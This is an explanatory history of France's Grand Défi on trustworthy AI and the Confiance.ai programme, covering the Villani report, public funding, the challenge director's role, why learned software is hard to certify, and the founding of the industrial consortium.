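# How France's Grand Défi on trustworthy AI led to the Confiance.ai programme

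## Before July 2018: the national AI strategy and the state's investment bodies

Confiance.ai, named after the French word for trust, was a four-year French research programme to build methods and software tools for using artificial intelligence in critical systems. It began in January 2021 as the technological pillar of the AI Grand Défi, a state-funded challenge to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them reliable. A council of ministers and outside experts chose the challenge in July 2018.

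A critical system is one whose accidents, breakdowns or errors could seriously harm people or property. Aircraft software is a common example. Before an airliner may carry passengers, an aviation authority must certify its software, which means formally finding that it meets stated requirements. The manufacturer's engineers supply the evidence by writing down what the software must do in each situation, then showing through reviews and tests that the code does it. They can do this because people wrote the rules in the code and can point to them. A neural network derives its behaviour from examples and contains no such list of rules.

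In *L'intelligence artificielle au service des entreprises*, the French economy ministry's press kit of mid-2019, Marko Erman, chief technology officer of the electronics and defence group Thales, argued that AI developed mainly for the consumer market was not transparent or intelligible enough for critical systems. He included aviation, space, ground transport, digital security and defence among these. Thales sells such systems and had just unveiled its own "TrUE AI" approach, so his argument was partly a sales pitch. But a government adviser with no commercial interest had identified the same problem a year earlier, when considering loans and job applications.

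### The Villani report

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, for advice on a French and European strategy for AI. Villani's mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. The resulting report, by Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018), covers subjects from data policy to farming. Its part on ethics deals with auditing, explanation and certification.

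The argument there starts from the "black box", a system whose inputs and outputs can be observed but whose inner workings are poorly understood. In classical programming, people write the rules by hand, so they can identify the one behind a given decision, such as a loan refused because the applicant's income was below a threshold. Nobody can write pixel-by-pixel rules for telling cats from dogs in photographs. A deep neural network instead learns hundreds of thousands or even millions of parameters and applies them to each new image, which makes it almost impossible to trace how it reached an answer. More transparent techniques, such as simple decision trees and Bayesian networks, existed but generally performed worse. Allowing only explainable systems to take decisions would therefore have reduced accuracy.

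Villani and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet guarantee the behaviour of a learning system in advance. They mentioned certification only in a parenthesis, where they described the formal certification of learning as still "un objet de recherche" (a subject for research). They concluded that society would have to rely on audits after the event, but admitted that the capacity to carry these out was almost non-existent. Audit methods were at an early stage, and companies had commercial reasons to keep their algorithms secret.

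Villani and colleagues proposed a body of sworn experts whose findings would count as evidence in court. These auditors would not always need the source code. To test a recruitment site for sex bias, they could submit many invented CVs from men and women with the same careers, then compare the interviews and salaries offered. The state might require the company to provide a special interface for these tests. Villani and colleagues also expected cheating, since a company could show inspectors a different version from the one in use, and recalled the scandal over cars programmed to defeat emissions tests.

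Villani and colleagues proposed that France publicly fund research on explaining AI models, along the same lines as a programme that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had opened in August 2016. DARPA was funding work on models that are easier to explain, clearer user interfaces, and the mental processes that make an explanation satisfying. It had selected 13 projects, and Oregon State University alone had obtained €5.2 million over three years for eight researchers.

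A recruitment site can be audited after the event, because a rejected applicant can go to court and the operator can then correct the program, but aviation authorities need evidence before an aircraft carries passengers. The 2018 report described how to provide guarantees in advance as an open research problem. This was harder than auditing after the event, and it mattered most to the makers of critical systems.

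### AI for Humanity

President Emmanuel Macron announced the national strategy in a speech at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018, three weeks after Villani's mission ended. Cassard (2019), in *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*, describes the summit as a day of debates and speeches organised around the publication of the Villani report and the president's announcement. The strategy took its name, AI for Humanity, from the summit.

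The national AI strategy came with €1.5 billion of public money over five years. Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* also lists €500 million of private funding and names Inria, the national research institute for computer science and mathematics, as coordinator. The economy ministry took charge of the economic part. Villani and colleagues had asked for a coordinator working across the ministries. Bertrand Pailhès held such a post by September 2019, according to the record of a parliamentary hearing, OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019).

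The money for companies came from more than one source. By mid-2019 the Ministère de l'Économie et des Finances counted €250 million for large AI projects from the state's long-running investment programme, and €100 million for three Grands Défis on AI from a new innovation fund. The Grands Défis made up about a fifteenth of the headline sum.

### Who managed and who decided

The long-running programme was the Programme d'investissements d'avenir (PIA), or "investments for the future", through which France has funded research and innovation since 2010. It grew out of a commission led by two former prime ministers, Alain Juppé and Michel Rocard, which in November 2009 proposed €35 billion of exceptional long-term investment. A representative of the state audit office told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the programme's financial rules were meant to protect this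 money from cuts and unforeseen changes in yearly budgets. The next two rounds were smaller, between €10 billion and €12 billion each, the audit office said at another Assemblée nationale hearing. The third round, launched in 2017, was under way when Macron spoke.

The General Secretariat for Investment (SGPI), which steered the PIA, is an office under the prime minister and belongs to no ministry. This matters for a subject such as safe AI, which concerns transport, defence, health and industry at once. *Notre ambition pour l'investissement et l'innovation*, a French government press kit of 21 June 2018, describes the SGPI as the state's investor. It carries out the PIA, monitors and evaluates the results, and can propose moving money between initiatives. It also coordinated the ministries' work on a wider €57 billion investment plan, which included the third PIA. Julien Chiaroni would later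 direct the AI Grand Défi from this office.

The choice of the Grands Défis, however, lay with a new body, the Innovation Council. The economy minister and the minister for research chaired it jointly. Four other members of the government sat with them, responsible for ecological transition, the armed forces, public accounts and digital affairs. The health minister had no seat, although one of the first two challenges concerned medical diagnosis. Six outside experts made up the other half:

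- Benoît Potier, head of the industrial gas company Air Liquide
- Isabelle Ryl, acting head of technology transfer and industrial partnerships at Inria
- Eric Carreel, founder of Withings, a maker of connected devices
- Isabelle de Crémoux, head of the venture capital firm Seventure Partners
- Jean-Michel Dalle, an economist and head of the start-up incubator Agoranov
- Marie Meynadier, head of the medical imaging company EOS Imaging

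Among the group's members, Ryl did the research most closely related to certification, on verifying security properties. The others worked mostly in business creation and finance. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, and the Agence nationale de la recherche, which funds research projects, attended the meetings because they already distributed much of the state's innovation money.

The Conseil de l'innovation first met on 18 July 2018. In the press kit for that meeting, it committed to setting strategic priorities, simplifying a system of innovation grants that had grown too complex, and taking high risks while accepting the failures that come with them (Conseil de l'innovation, 2018).

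### The fund that paid

The government had created the Innovation and Industry Fund (FII) on 15 January 2018 with assets of €10 billion. About €1.6 billion came from the sale of state holdings in the energy company Engie and the carmaker Renault. The remaining €8.4 billion or so consisted of shares in the electricity company EDF and in Thales. The state would spend only the return. At an expected 2.5% a year, €10 billion yields €250 million, and the Conseil de l'innovation divided it as follows:

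| Use | Planned yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Grands Défis | about €150 million |
| Grants to science-based start-ups, through Bpifrance | €70 million |
| Nano 2022 plan | €25 million |
| Left to the council's judgement | about €5 million |

Sources give different figures for the Grands Défis' share. The French government put it at about €140 million in June 2018, and the Conseil de l'innovation (2018) put it at about €150 million that December. PRISSMA's *Funding*, a web page of a research project that the fund helped to finance, gives a figure of about €120 million.

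Macron's plan promised at least €100 million of this money to AI subjects over three years, an average of about €33 million a year, or a little over a fifth of the €150 million. The June press kit set out a ceiling of €50 million for each Grand Défi and a plan for three to five new ones every year. Three at the ceiling would commit the whole yearly envelope of €150 million, and five would commit €250 million, the fund's entire return. Most challenges would therefore have to cost less than the maximum, and they did. The one on ecological transition that the council added in December 2018 received €30 million, and the three on AI averaged about €33 million each.

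The state audit office, the Cour des comptes, wanted the FII abolished and its money moved into the general budget. It recommended this in its report on the 2018 budget and again in the next two. Its 2021 report, *Les aides publiques à l'innovation des entreprises*, gives the reasons. The FII paid for actions very close to those of the PIA, but through separate agreements and accounts at Bpifrance, so Parliament could not see in one place what the state spent on innovation. The fund also paid out only €295.9 million of the €662.7 million it took in between 2018 and 2020, or 45%. Some of the delay was to be expected, since the first Grands Défis started only in 2019 and multi-year programmes make many of their payments in later years.

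The auditors also objected to the fund's design. It was meant to give innovation a steady income of its own, but it was made up mostly of listed shares and so depended on dividends, which companies can cut. In 2020, within three years of the fund's creation, dividends were too low to meet its income target, and the state had to top it up from the ordinary budget.

The Cour des comptes usually annexes ministers' replies to its reports, but this rule does not cover reports requested by parliament, as this one was by the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale. The government's case therefore has to be drawn from what it said and did elsewhere. In its June 2018 press kit, it argued that innovation policy needs lasting resources that can withstand economic swings. The Cour agreed that stability was needed but denied that the FII could provide it, and the 2020 top-up is good evidence for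 its view. The government kept the fund, but partly met the Cour's objection by planning to pay for the Grands Défis out of the PIA from 2021, the year in which a fourth PIA round of €20 billion over five years began and Confiance.ai started.

### What counted as a Grand Défi

The Conseil de l'innovation set four criteria. A Grand Défi had to:

- tackle a technological obstacle in a field that researchers had so far explored little
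- answer a public need in health, safety, mobility or sustainable development
- offer commercial prospects, with the aim of putting an innovative product or service on the market
- draw on an existing pool of excellent French companies and laboratories

AI for critical systems easily meets the first two criteria, and it meets the fourth because France has aerospace, defence and transport companies. It fits the third less well, because a method for showing that an automatic braking system is safe may find few buyers of its own, and much of its value lies in allowing other products onto the market.

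For the first challenges, the government relied on the consultations that Villani's mission had conducted instead of holding new ones. It promised broader consultations for later rounds.

The method drew partly on DARPA, which the French government cited as an example of a state agency paying for projects too uncertain for private investors. The state would choose the problem and use competition to find the technology that solved it best. A challenge should therefore allow several technical approaches and not depend on a single breakthrough. Evaluators would check each project against milestones set at the start, and could stop it if it missed them.

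Each challenge was to have one project director. The council wanted someone with scientific and entrepreneurial skills, a recognised record in the field and the ability to bring rival organisations together. The director would define the lines of research and the funding methods, lead the selected teams, and question and evaluate their projects. The appointment lasted as long as the challenge, three to five years, and was not renewable. Directors could help remove regulatory obstacles, but only jointly with the administrations responsible for them. The director of the AI Grand Défi could therefore fund better evidence about an AI system, but the existing authorities still decided whether to certify it.

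## July 2018 to 2020: the challenge, its director and its three pillars

On 18 July 2018 the Conseil de l'innovation framed the AI Grand Défi as a question of how to secure, certify and make reliable the systems that use artificial intelligence. In an explanation of little more than a page, it first said that French companies and laboratories were good at designing critical real-time software and at formal proof, which means showing mathematically that a program has a given property whatever its inputs. The council wanted people to be able to trust AI as they had come to trust conventional software. It was thinking of autonomous machines, decisions where errors are intolerable (such as in justice and medical diagnosis), and decisions that must treat people fairly.

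The stated aim was to make autonomous AI systems transparent and auditable. The council suggested several lines of work:

- methods that analyse an algorithm together with its training data, detect biases and propose corrections
- ways of explaining how a system reaches its decisions
- possibly, formal proof of learning software, which the council called a difficult question

Auditing the algorithm and the data together makes sense because the same code, trained on two sets of past hiring decisions, can rank the same applicants differently. For this work the council cited a trustworthy AI programme at NIST, the American standards and measurement agency. The council took its plan for explainability from DARPA's Explainable AI programme, as the Villani report had, and expected to need designers, neuroscientists and psychologists as well as computer scientists.

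The council used the word "certify" in its question but not in the explanation that followed. It listed research bodies, trade associations and companies such as Renault, Airbus, Thales and Safran as possible partners, but no certification authority. It also limited the work to proofs of concept.

### Why learned software is hard to certify

The usual certification method needs a complete specification. Julien Chiaroni, who became the challenge's director, wrote in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle* (Chiaroni, 2021) that learned software lacks one because designers use data "non pas à programmer, mais à estimer un modèle" (not to program a model but to estimate one).

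In a camera system that must detect pedestrians, for example, thousands of labelled photographs serve as the specification. If few of them show people in wheelchairs, reviewers won't find that gap by reading the code. Testing every line helps little, because a typical network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph is enough to run nearly all of the code.

Formal proof has the same problem. Researchers can prove that a network gives the same answer for a given image and every image that differs from it by no more than a small amount, a property called local robustness. Chiaroni cited a 2018 method of this kind by Zhang and colleagues. Such a proof covers only images close to the original, so it does not establish what the network will do with a pedestrian seen from another angle. It also does not establish that the original answer was right.

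That leaves testing, which takes a very long time. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn). If testers see no failure in *n* hours, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which that probability is below 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. To show a rate below one failure in a million hours, they need about three million hours without a failure. Driving day and night, one car would take some 340 years and a thousand cars about four months. For failures that would destroy an airliner, the customary limit is one in a billion flight hours, and showing that a system meets it would take about three billion hours of testing.

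Even these figures are valid only if the test conditions resemble those in service. Three million hours on dry motorways would be weak evidence of how the system performs in Alpine snow. If the manufacturer then retrains the network, the result is, strictly speaking, a new system with no test hours.

### Finding a director

The Conseil de l'innovation approved the choice of two programme directors on 13 December 2018, one for each AI challenge, according to the French government's *Conclusions de la réunion du Conseil de l'innovation* (2018). It withheld their names until they were free of their obligations to their employers. It described the director chosen for the AI Grand Défi as a man with degrees in engineering and political science who was director of strategy at "un grand institut de recherche" (a large research institute). He had helped to draw up and implement the institute's AI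 strategy. Before that, he had held scientific and managerial posts in digital technology and nanoelectronics, and had worked on research partnerships meant to transfer technology to industry.

Chiaroni was appointed on 1 March 2019, more than seven months after the challenge was chosen. Inria's *Newsletter numéro 0* (2019) announced the appointment together with that of Olivier Clatz, who took the challenge on medical diagnosis. Clatz had the entrepreneurial experience that the council wanted, as he had co-founded and run a start-up that applied AI to medical images. Chiaroni had managed research and worked with industry, which was arguably better preparation for a challenge whose main users would be large manufacturers.

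### What the director could decide

The SGPI's *Directeur-trice de programme « Amélioration des diagnostics médicaux par l'intelligence artificielle »*, the official description of Clatz's post, gives the fullest account of the job. Chiaroni's powers were probably much the same, since both posts came from the same council and fund.

The director had wide powers. He proposed the overall approach and could split the challenge into smaller ones, provided that the results fitted together at the end. He also proposed how to find the teams, which could be through a competition between start-ups, an open technical contest, a joint project between companies and laboratories, a public purchase, or an existing PIA procedure. He then selected the best projects, followed their technical progress, spending and business plans, redirected them where necessary and stopped those that failed. Inria expected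 Chiaroni and the other directors to define their challenges more precisely, and planned for the challenges to open in the summer of 2019.

The council kept control of the subject and the money, and a separate public operator signed the contracts with the winning teams. The director's post was attached to the SGPI, but the director answered to a steering committee of senior ministry officials, SGPI staff and outside experts, which assessed both his performance and the progress of the challenge. Applicants for the post also had to declare any risk of a conflict of interest, which was sensible because the director would choose between companies and laboratories in the field he came from.

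### Chiaroni's case for technical proof

Chiaroni published his argument in March 2021, two months after Confiance.ai began. His article opens with sentences taken almost word for word from the council's 2018 text, but soon departs from it.

Chiaroni began by separating critical uses of AI from the rest. Search engines and voice assistants need ethical safeguards and transparency, but their mistakes rarely endanger anyone. He quoted a speech by the armed forces minister, who had said that a bad film recommendation might do little more than spoil an evening. An error by a self-driving car can kill, and Chiaroni noted that people had sometimes fooled such a car's guidance by altering what it perceived, so that it drove against the traffic. He gave Tesla as an example.

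For these uses, he argued, engineers must establish trust in the whole system. He counted the training data as part of the product because the product's behaviour depends so heavily on them. The algorithm may have several parts, as when one program learns rules from a database and another applies them. The electronics matter too, because a pedestrian detector that works perfectly in the laboratory becomes dangerous if the cheaper processor in the car delivers its answer half a second late. Engineers must also define the context of use, which can change during the product's life. An audit of the algorithm alone would miss both the slow processor and a car driven on roads it wasn't designed for.

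Chiaroni then named the properties that a maker should be able to demonstrate. These included robustness, which he defined as giving correct answers even in unfamiliar situations or under attack. They also included controllability, which means that the system does what its designers expect and nothing else, and stays within its operating domain. He wanted certification only for products whose risks call for it.

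His method was to gather evidence throughout design instead of relying only on a final test. Engineers would show that their data represent the operating domain, verify the algorithms, and record how they built the system. This was meant to reduce the number of tests needed for approval, which matters given the three million hours. Engineers would run many of the remaining tests in simulation.

The article concludes that regulation and broad principles are essential, but that companies must prove their systems apply them. Chiaroni was surely right, because a company can sign a charter in favour of robust AI without being able to measure robustness.

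Simulation is the weakest part of the plan. Chiaroni acknowledged that somebody would have to validate the simulators, and suggested feeding them real data and comparing their results with those of real tests. This should work for ordinary driving, but real data are scarcest for rare accidents, so engineers have the least reason to trust a simulator where it would save the most testing.

### What engineering evidence leaves open

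Engineers can measure how often a system fails in a defined operating domain, but a regulator or legislature must decide how many failures the public should accept. Fairness raises a similar difficulty. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and that 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. A bank with a perfect predictor would approve exactly those people, so the approval rates would be unequal. If the bank had to approve 70 in each group, it would refuse 10 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 10 in the second who would not. Engineers can report the results of either policy, but choosing between them is an ethical and legal decision.

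The law may also require something other than reliability. Under a French law of 2016, which Chiaroni cited, a public authority that uses an algorithm to make a decision about a person must say so and, on request, give that person the rules and main features of the processing. These duties would still apply if the authority proved that its system was right 99.9% of the time. Chiaroni put ethics and values first in his list of requirements, but almost all of the method he then described concerned the other requirements.

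He wrote more about institutions in a later report with Arno Pons, of the think tank Digital New Deal. The report made 18 proposals. In an interview with the news site ActuIA in July 2022, the two men recommended official labels for AI products. They opposed letting companies label their own products because they thought this would make dominant firms even more opaque. They wanted different bodies to set values, turn regulations into standards, and carry out audits and certification. They also proposed a European counterpart to NIST, or to France's national testing laboratory, the LNE, that could issue labels for the whole European Union.

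Official labels would at least prevent a company from certifying its own products. But Pons and Chiaroni also presented trusted AI as a way for European industry to win markets from the large American technology companies. A labelling body set up for that purpose would have trouble persuading an American company that it judged products only on their safety. Chiaroni's 2021 article had also mentioned economic opportunity and digital sovereignty, but its main argument was about the risk to people and property, and would apply equally to a product from any country.

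### The three pillars

The AI Grand Défi's structure closely followed the technical part of Chiaroni's argument. PRISSMA's *AI Grand Challenges* describes three pillars: the design and industrialisation of robust systems, their evaluation, and a set of standards for certifying them. Confiance.ai was the design pillar.

The PRISSMA project was the core of the evaluation pillar. It dealt with self-driving vehicles, which are especially hard to test. AFNOR, the French standards body, led the work on standards.

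A driverless shuttle bus illustrates how the pillars were meant to fit together. Its manufacturer would use design tools to check that the training images cover night, rain and crowded stops. Evaluators would then test the finished shuttle in simulation and on real roads. Standards would specify what both should measure and how to report it, so that an authority could compare one shuttle with another. If any of the three were missing, the others would be much less useful. Without an agreed standard, for example, the manufacturer could not know whether the authority would accept its simulations as evidence.

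A French programme had the least control over standards, because AFNOR could bring French proposals to international bodies but needed other countries to agree. In 2021 Chiaroni pointed to work at ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, on AI terminology and risk management, and to a first AI roadmap from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Thales' *Trustworthy AI Engineering* (2026) describes a similar situation. EUROCAE, a European group, and SAE, an American-based one, jointly develop guidelines for certifying AI in critical systems, while ISO and the European body CENELEC contribute standards that apply across industries.

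It also needed more companies to take part. Start-ups usually cannot afford to send engineers to standards committees for years, as large groups such as Thales can. In December 2021, according to ActuIA's profile page *Julien Chiaroni*, AFNOR, the SGPI and the start-up association France Digitale issued a joint statement on bringing smaller technology companies into AI standardisation. The same page lists an October 2022 partnership between Confiance.ai and the German electrical engineering association VDE to create a label for trusted and responsible AI. VDE is independent of the companies whose products it would judge, but it is not a state body, so the plan only partly matched the official labelling that Chiaroni and Pons had recommended three months earlier.

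### From auditing algorithms to engineering products

The emphasis of the challenge changed a good deal between December 2018 and March 2021. When the Conseil de l'innovation approved the challenge's director in December 2018, it still gave the aim as transparency and auditability, in the same words as in July. By March 2021 Chiaroni was writing about "une IA de confiance pour l'industrie" (trusted AI for industry), and most of his article concerned how to design, test and certify products.

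The earlier subjects remained, but in altered form. In 2018 the council had treated bias mainly as a question of fair treatment. Chiaroni still gave discrimination as an example of bias, but when discussing testing he described it as a fault in a data set with too many cases of one kind. Auditability now meant being able to understand a system's wrong decision and correct it afterwards. Explainability became one desirable property among several, and ActuIA's *Confiance.ai, a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI* lists it beside robustness and reliability in the method the programme eventually produced.

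Part of this change was present from the start, since the council's question contained the words "secure" and "certify" and its list of possible partners included many manufacturers. Chiaroni's background in industrial research probably pushed the challenge further in the same direction. Funding was also a reason. Manufacturers that need evidence of safety before they can sell a product have a strong motive to help pay for research on how to produce that evidence, while courts and rejected job applicants are unlikely to finance audit tools. Justice, which the council had named in 2018 as a field that cannot tolerate error, does not appear in PRISSMA's description of the three pillars.

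## 2019 to July 2021: building and launching Confiance.ai

The CEA, France's atomic energy commission, also does much research on digital technology. It began planning a programme on trusted AI in 2018, the year the Conseil de l'innovation chose the challenge, and later became a founding partner of Confiance.ai. François Terrier, who had directed the CEA's research on systems and software engineering since 1994, took charge of building the programme in 2019.

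As Terrier explained in *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), the CEA wanted to bring together safety engineers, who trace each written requirement to the finished code, and AI developers, who collect data, experiment and keep what works. Its workshops for both groups drew large audiences.

Terrier was fairly hopeful about formal proof. Some learned systems do have a mathematical specification. For ACAS Xu, an anti-collision system for aircraft, engineers can define the correct manoeuvres precisely and then try to prove that a network follows them. The main difficulty is the amount of computation. He also recalled that in 1979 the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had expected program verification to fail, whereas certification processes in aviation, rail and nuclear power now recommend it. That history is only partly reassuring, because a pedestrian detector, unlike those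 programs, has no specification.

### The industrial manifesto

On 3 July 2019, four months after Chiaroni's appointment, eight companies and the economy ministry signed a manifesto on AI for industry. The companies were Air Liquide, Dassault Aviation, EDF, Renault, Safran, Thales, the oil company Total and the car-parts maker Valeo. Dassault Aviation's press release of that day, *AI for Humanity* (2019), lists the subjects they had in common. The list starts with trust, explainability and even certification ("voire la certification"), and also includes maintenance, logistics and the use of AI in design.

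The signatories presented AI mainly as a source of growth and jobs. They wanted to pool research so as to reach critical mass sooner, recruit good people in France, and keep French companies technologically independent. They promised a joint assessment by September 2019 and an action plan by the end of the year.

In their July 2021 launch press release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), the partners presented the programme as a continuation of the manifesto and said that six of them had signed it. ActuIA repeated the claim, but one of the six, Airbus, had not signed. The five signatories among the partners at the launch were Air Liquide, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo. Another signatory, EDF, had been a partner in December 2020.

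### Nine months on a shared roadmap

The partners spent nine months drawing up a common roadmap, probably in 2020, since by that December they could list the scientific problems they wanted to solve. The roadmap had five main lines of work, none specific to one industry: characterising AI, designing it to be trustworthy from the start, engineering data and knowledge, engineering whole systems that contain AI, and embedding AI in machines.

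Companies in different industries could share this work because they faced many of the same problems. A carmaker training a system to recognise pedestrians and a shipbuilder training one to recognise small boats both need to know whether their images include enough foggy scenes. They would still differ in how many errors they could accept and which authority they had to convince.

Many of the partners were also customers and suppliers more than rivals. Safran makes engines for Airbus aircraft, and Valeo sells equipment to Renault and every other large carmaker. If Valeo supplies a camera with a neural network, Renault has to judge the evidence that it works. This is simpler when both companies measure robustness in the same way. Even direct competitors, such as the IT services companies Atos and Sopra Steria, could benefit from a shared method, because an authority is more likely to accept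 a method that a whole industry uses than one that a single company invented for its own product.

Saving money can't have been the main reason. Confiance.ai's budget was €45 million over four years, or about €11 million a year for all the partners together. Valeo's *AI for Humanity* (2019), the English version of the manifesto release, puts Valeo's research and development spending at €2 billion in 2018 and Safran's at around €1.5 billion. Specialists were scarcer than money. Valeo, which said it was on track to become a major player in AI for cars, had 200 AI experts, and few of them can have known much about certifying aircraft.

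### Why IRT SystemX ran it

The state put IRT SystemX in charge of assembling and steering the programme. SystemX, founded in 2012, was one of the technological research institutes created under the PIA, the state's investment programme. The launch release doesn't explain the choice, but the institute's profile suggests several possible reasons.

IRT SystemX worked on transport, industry, defence and the environment, and its specialities included AI and the dependability of critical systems. The consortium's other IRT, Saint Exupéry in Toulouse, concentrated on aerospace. The institute's own *SystemX, fer de lance de la transformation numérique* (2021) describes SystemX as a "creuset" (melting pot) for the academic and industrial worlds. Because SystemX made neither cars nor aircraft, Renault and Airbus could give it their use cases (real industrial tasks for trying out a method) without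 helping a competitor.

SystemX coordinated the programme and also contributed research "in the same way as the other partners", according to its *Design and industrialise trustworthy AI-based critical systems*. It therefore had an interest in how the partners divided the work. Emmanuelle Escorihuela chaired the programme's steering committee.

### The seven projects

On 10 December 2020 the partners opened a call to academic laboratories, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2020). It divides the programme into two supporting projects and five that would develop methods and tools. Each had several tasks, of which these are examples:

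1. Integration and use cases: put the other projects' tools on a common software base and choose the industrial cases for testing them.
2. Processes, methods and tools: revise conventional engineering so that it deals with malicious attacks on AI.
3. Characterisation and qualification: detect, while a system is running, inputs unlike its training data.
4. Design: find training methods that give a model the required properties by construction.
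5. Data and knowledge engineering: measure how much of the operating domain a data set covers.
6. Integration, verification, validation and qualification: approve a system in stages as it changes.
7. Embedded AI: make models work within the limits on size, weight, energy and response time in a vehicle or machine.

The third project's task matters because a network usually gives an answer whether or not its training data included anything similar. If it has been trained to sort road users into cars, cyclists and pedestrians, it will put a horse into one of those classes. A separate monitor can compare each image with the training data and signal the car to slow down when the difference exceeds a set limit. This limit is hard to choose. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly rejects one ordinary image in a thousand would give 108 false alarms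 an hour. Raising the limit would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more unfamiliar objects, such as horses.

With design by construction, engineers would have less to check afterwards. For example, the partners asked for models that incorporate physical knowledge. A model that estimates braking distance could be structured so that its estimate never falls as speed rises. Engineers would then know this holds at every speed, including speeds missing from the data, although the estimates could still be wrong.

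Coverage is hard to measure because conditions can combine in so many ways. Ten conditions, such as light, rain and road surface, with five possible values each, give nearly ten million combinations. No manufacturer can photograph them all, and many don't matter. Terrier noted that testers struggle even to define coverage of such a space. The partners asked laboratories for ways to measure coverage and for simulated data to fill the gaps.

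The embedded project dealt with a problem that appears late in development, when engineers often round the numbers in a network so that it runs faster on a small processor. Most answers stay the same, but an image that the original network only just classified as a pedestrian may now be classified as something else. Any earlier test or proof applied to the original network, so the partners wanted a way to guarantee that the embedded model matched the one from development. They also wanted to find out how hardware faults affect the embedded model.

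The call also covered human interaction, including explanations for the people who certify a system. But the partner lists of December 2020 and July 2021 include no certification authority, so the researchers would have to ask people outside the consortium which explanations certifiers would accept.

### Terms for the laboratories

The partners set aside up to 20% of the programme's budget for academic contributions. On the €45 million total that would be at most €9 million. A laboratory had until 25 January 2021 to send a proposal of no more than three pages, and could choose among four forms of collaboration:

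- a one-off study, such as a review of existing research or a trial of a published method
- more applied work to bring existing research closer to industrial use, done by a postdoctoral researcher
- basic research on an unsolved problem, usually by a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher
- another arrangement of the laboratory's own design

For a one-off study, the programme would pay either all the marginal costs or half the full cost, depending on the type of laboratory. In the next two cases, SystemX would employ the researcher and pay the laboratory for supervision. This kept the researchers close to the industrial partners, though it may have appealed less to laboratories that wanted to expand their own teams.

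Partner representatives would judge each proposal's team, scientific interest and relevance, and requested budget, then hold workshops with the chosen laboratories to match proposals to use cases. The laboratories could begin work from the third quarter of 2021, with doctoral students starting that autumn. A French doctorate normally takes three years, so these students would finish in autumn 2024, a few months before the programme ended, leaving very little time to turn a thesis into a tool engineers could use.

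### The founding partners

The December call lists 14 partners. Ten were companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, EDF, Renault, the warship builder Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four were the CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. The July 2021 release lists 13 partners, omitting EDF without explanation.

EDF runs France's nuclear power stations, so the consortium lost a company with long experience of showing a regulator that a system is safe. Energy was still among the first sectors where the partners planned to apply their tools. Two other signatories of the manifesto, Dassault Aviation and Total, appear on neither list.

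### The budget and its sources

The published figures for the money do not quite fit together.

| Source | Amount | What it was for | Origin given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt*, December 2020 | €30 million over four years | The whole AI Grand Défi | No fund named; companies and institutes would add their own contributions |
| Transport minister, in *Programme « Confiance.ai »*, July 2021 | €30 million | Confiance.ai | PIA |
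| Partners, in *Programme « Confiance.ai »*, July 2021 | €45 million for 2021 to 2024 | Confiance.ai | No breakdown |

The partners probably contributed the €15 million between the minister's figure and the total, which would make the programme two-thirds publicly funded. But if the whole challenge had €30 million and Confiance.ai received all of it, nothing was left for the pillars on evaluation and standards. Either the state had increased the challenge's budget by July, or one of the two statements was imprecise.

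The sources also disagree about which public fund paid. The Grands Défis were supposed to be financed by the FII, the 2018 innovation endowment, but the transport minister credited the PIA. The French government's budget report for 2023 gives the trusted AI challenge as an example under a budget line of the fourth PIA, in a sentence that describes the Grands Défis as financed by the FII. The agreement that governs this line dates from 2 June 2021, five months after work on Confiance.ai began.

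Confiance.ai was not funded from the third PIA's budget line called "Grands défis", which went to investment funds. Of that money, €500 million was mainly for funds that buy shares in listed technology companies, and €150 million was for a fund to protect technological sovereignty. The most likely explanation is that the state first planned to pay for Confiance.ai from the FII and moved some or all of the cost to the fourth PIA in 2021, as it intended to do for the Grands Défis in general. None of these documents gives the share each fund paid.

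The partners also announced more than 300 full-time equivalents in Toulouse and at Saclay, near Paris. The number makes more sense as a total of 300 years of work, or about 75 people at a time over four years, than as 300 people working throughout. The €45 million would come to about €150,000 per year of work on the first reading, but only €37,500 on the second, which is too little to employ an engineer.

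### January start, July launch

Work began in January 2021, while the call to laboratories was still open. The public launch was on 1 July, at a new Valeo research centre for self-driving vehicles. The partners opened a second call the same day, for start-ups and small companies.

Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, the minister delegate for transport, said France was adopting a complete set of rules for self-driving vehicles, the first in Europe, and therefore needed AI that was safe, performed well and could gain official approval. Cédric O, the secretary of state for digital affairs, said the programme's progress showed the success of the national AI strategy, although the programme was only six months old and had not yet delivered its first set of tools. He also defined trusted AI as AI for critical systems, a much narrower definition than the council's in 2018, which had included fair treatment.

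The partners promised an open platform of software tools, under French control, for designing, validating, deploying and maintaining AI in critical products. They would deliver working components every year and pass usable results to the companies in the consortium from the start. They expected the tools to cut development costs and guarantee that products worked properly. In December they had been more cautious, writing only of strengthening trust and moving towards certification. *Programme « Confiance.ai »* repeats the council's remark that justice and medical diagnosis cannot tolerate error, but neither field is among the first sectors of application, which include cars, aircraft, defence and shipping.

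Escorihuela said that many demonstrators already existed and that the challenge was to turn them into critical industrial systems. This goal went further than the council's 2018 plan, which had stopped at proofs of concept.

Chiaroni promised a technical framework for the AI regulation that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Among other things, the proposal would require high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but manufacturers would still need to know how to measure robustness and what evidence to keep. He had already called for a technical framework in March, in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle*, but its purpose there was to bring AI into critical systems. After the Commission published its proposal, he could offer the same methods as a way to comply with a European law.

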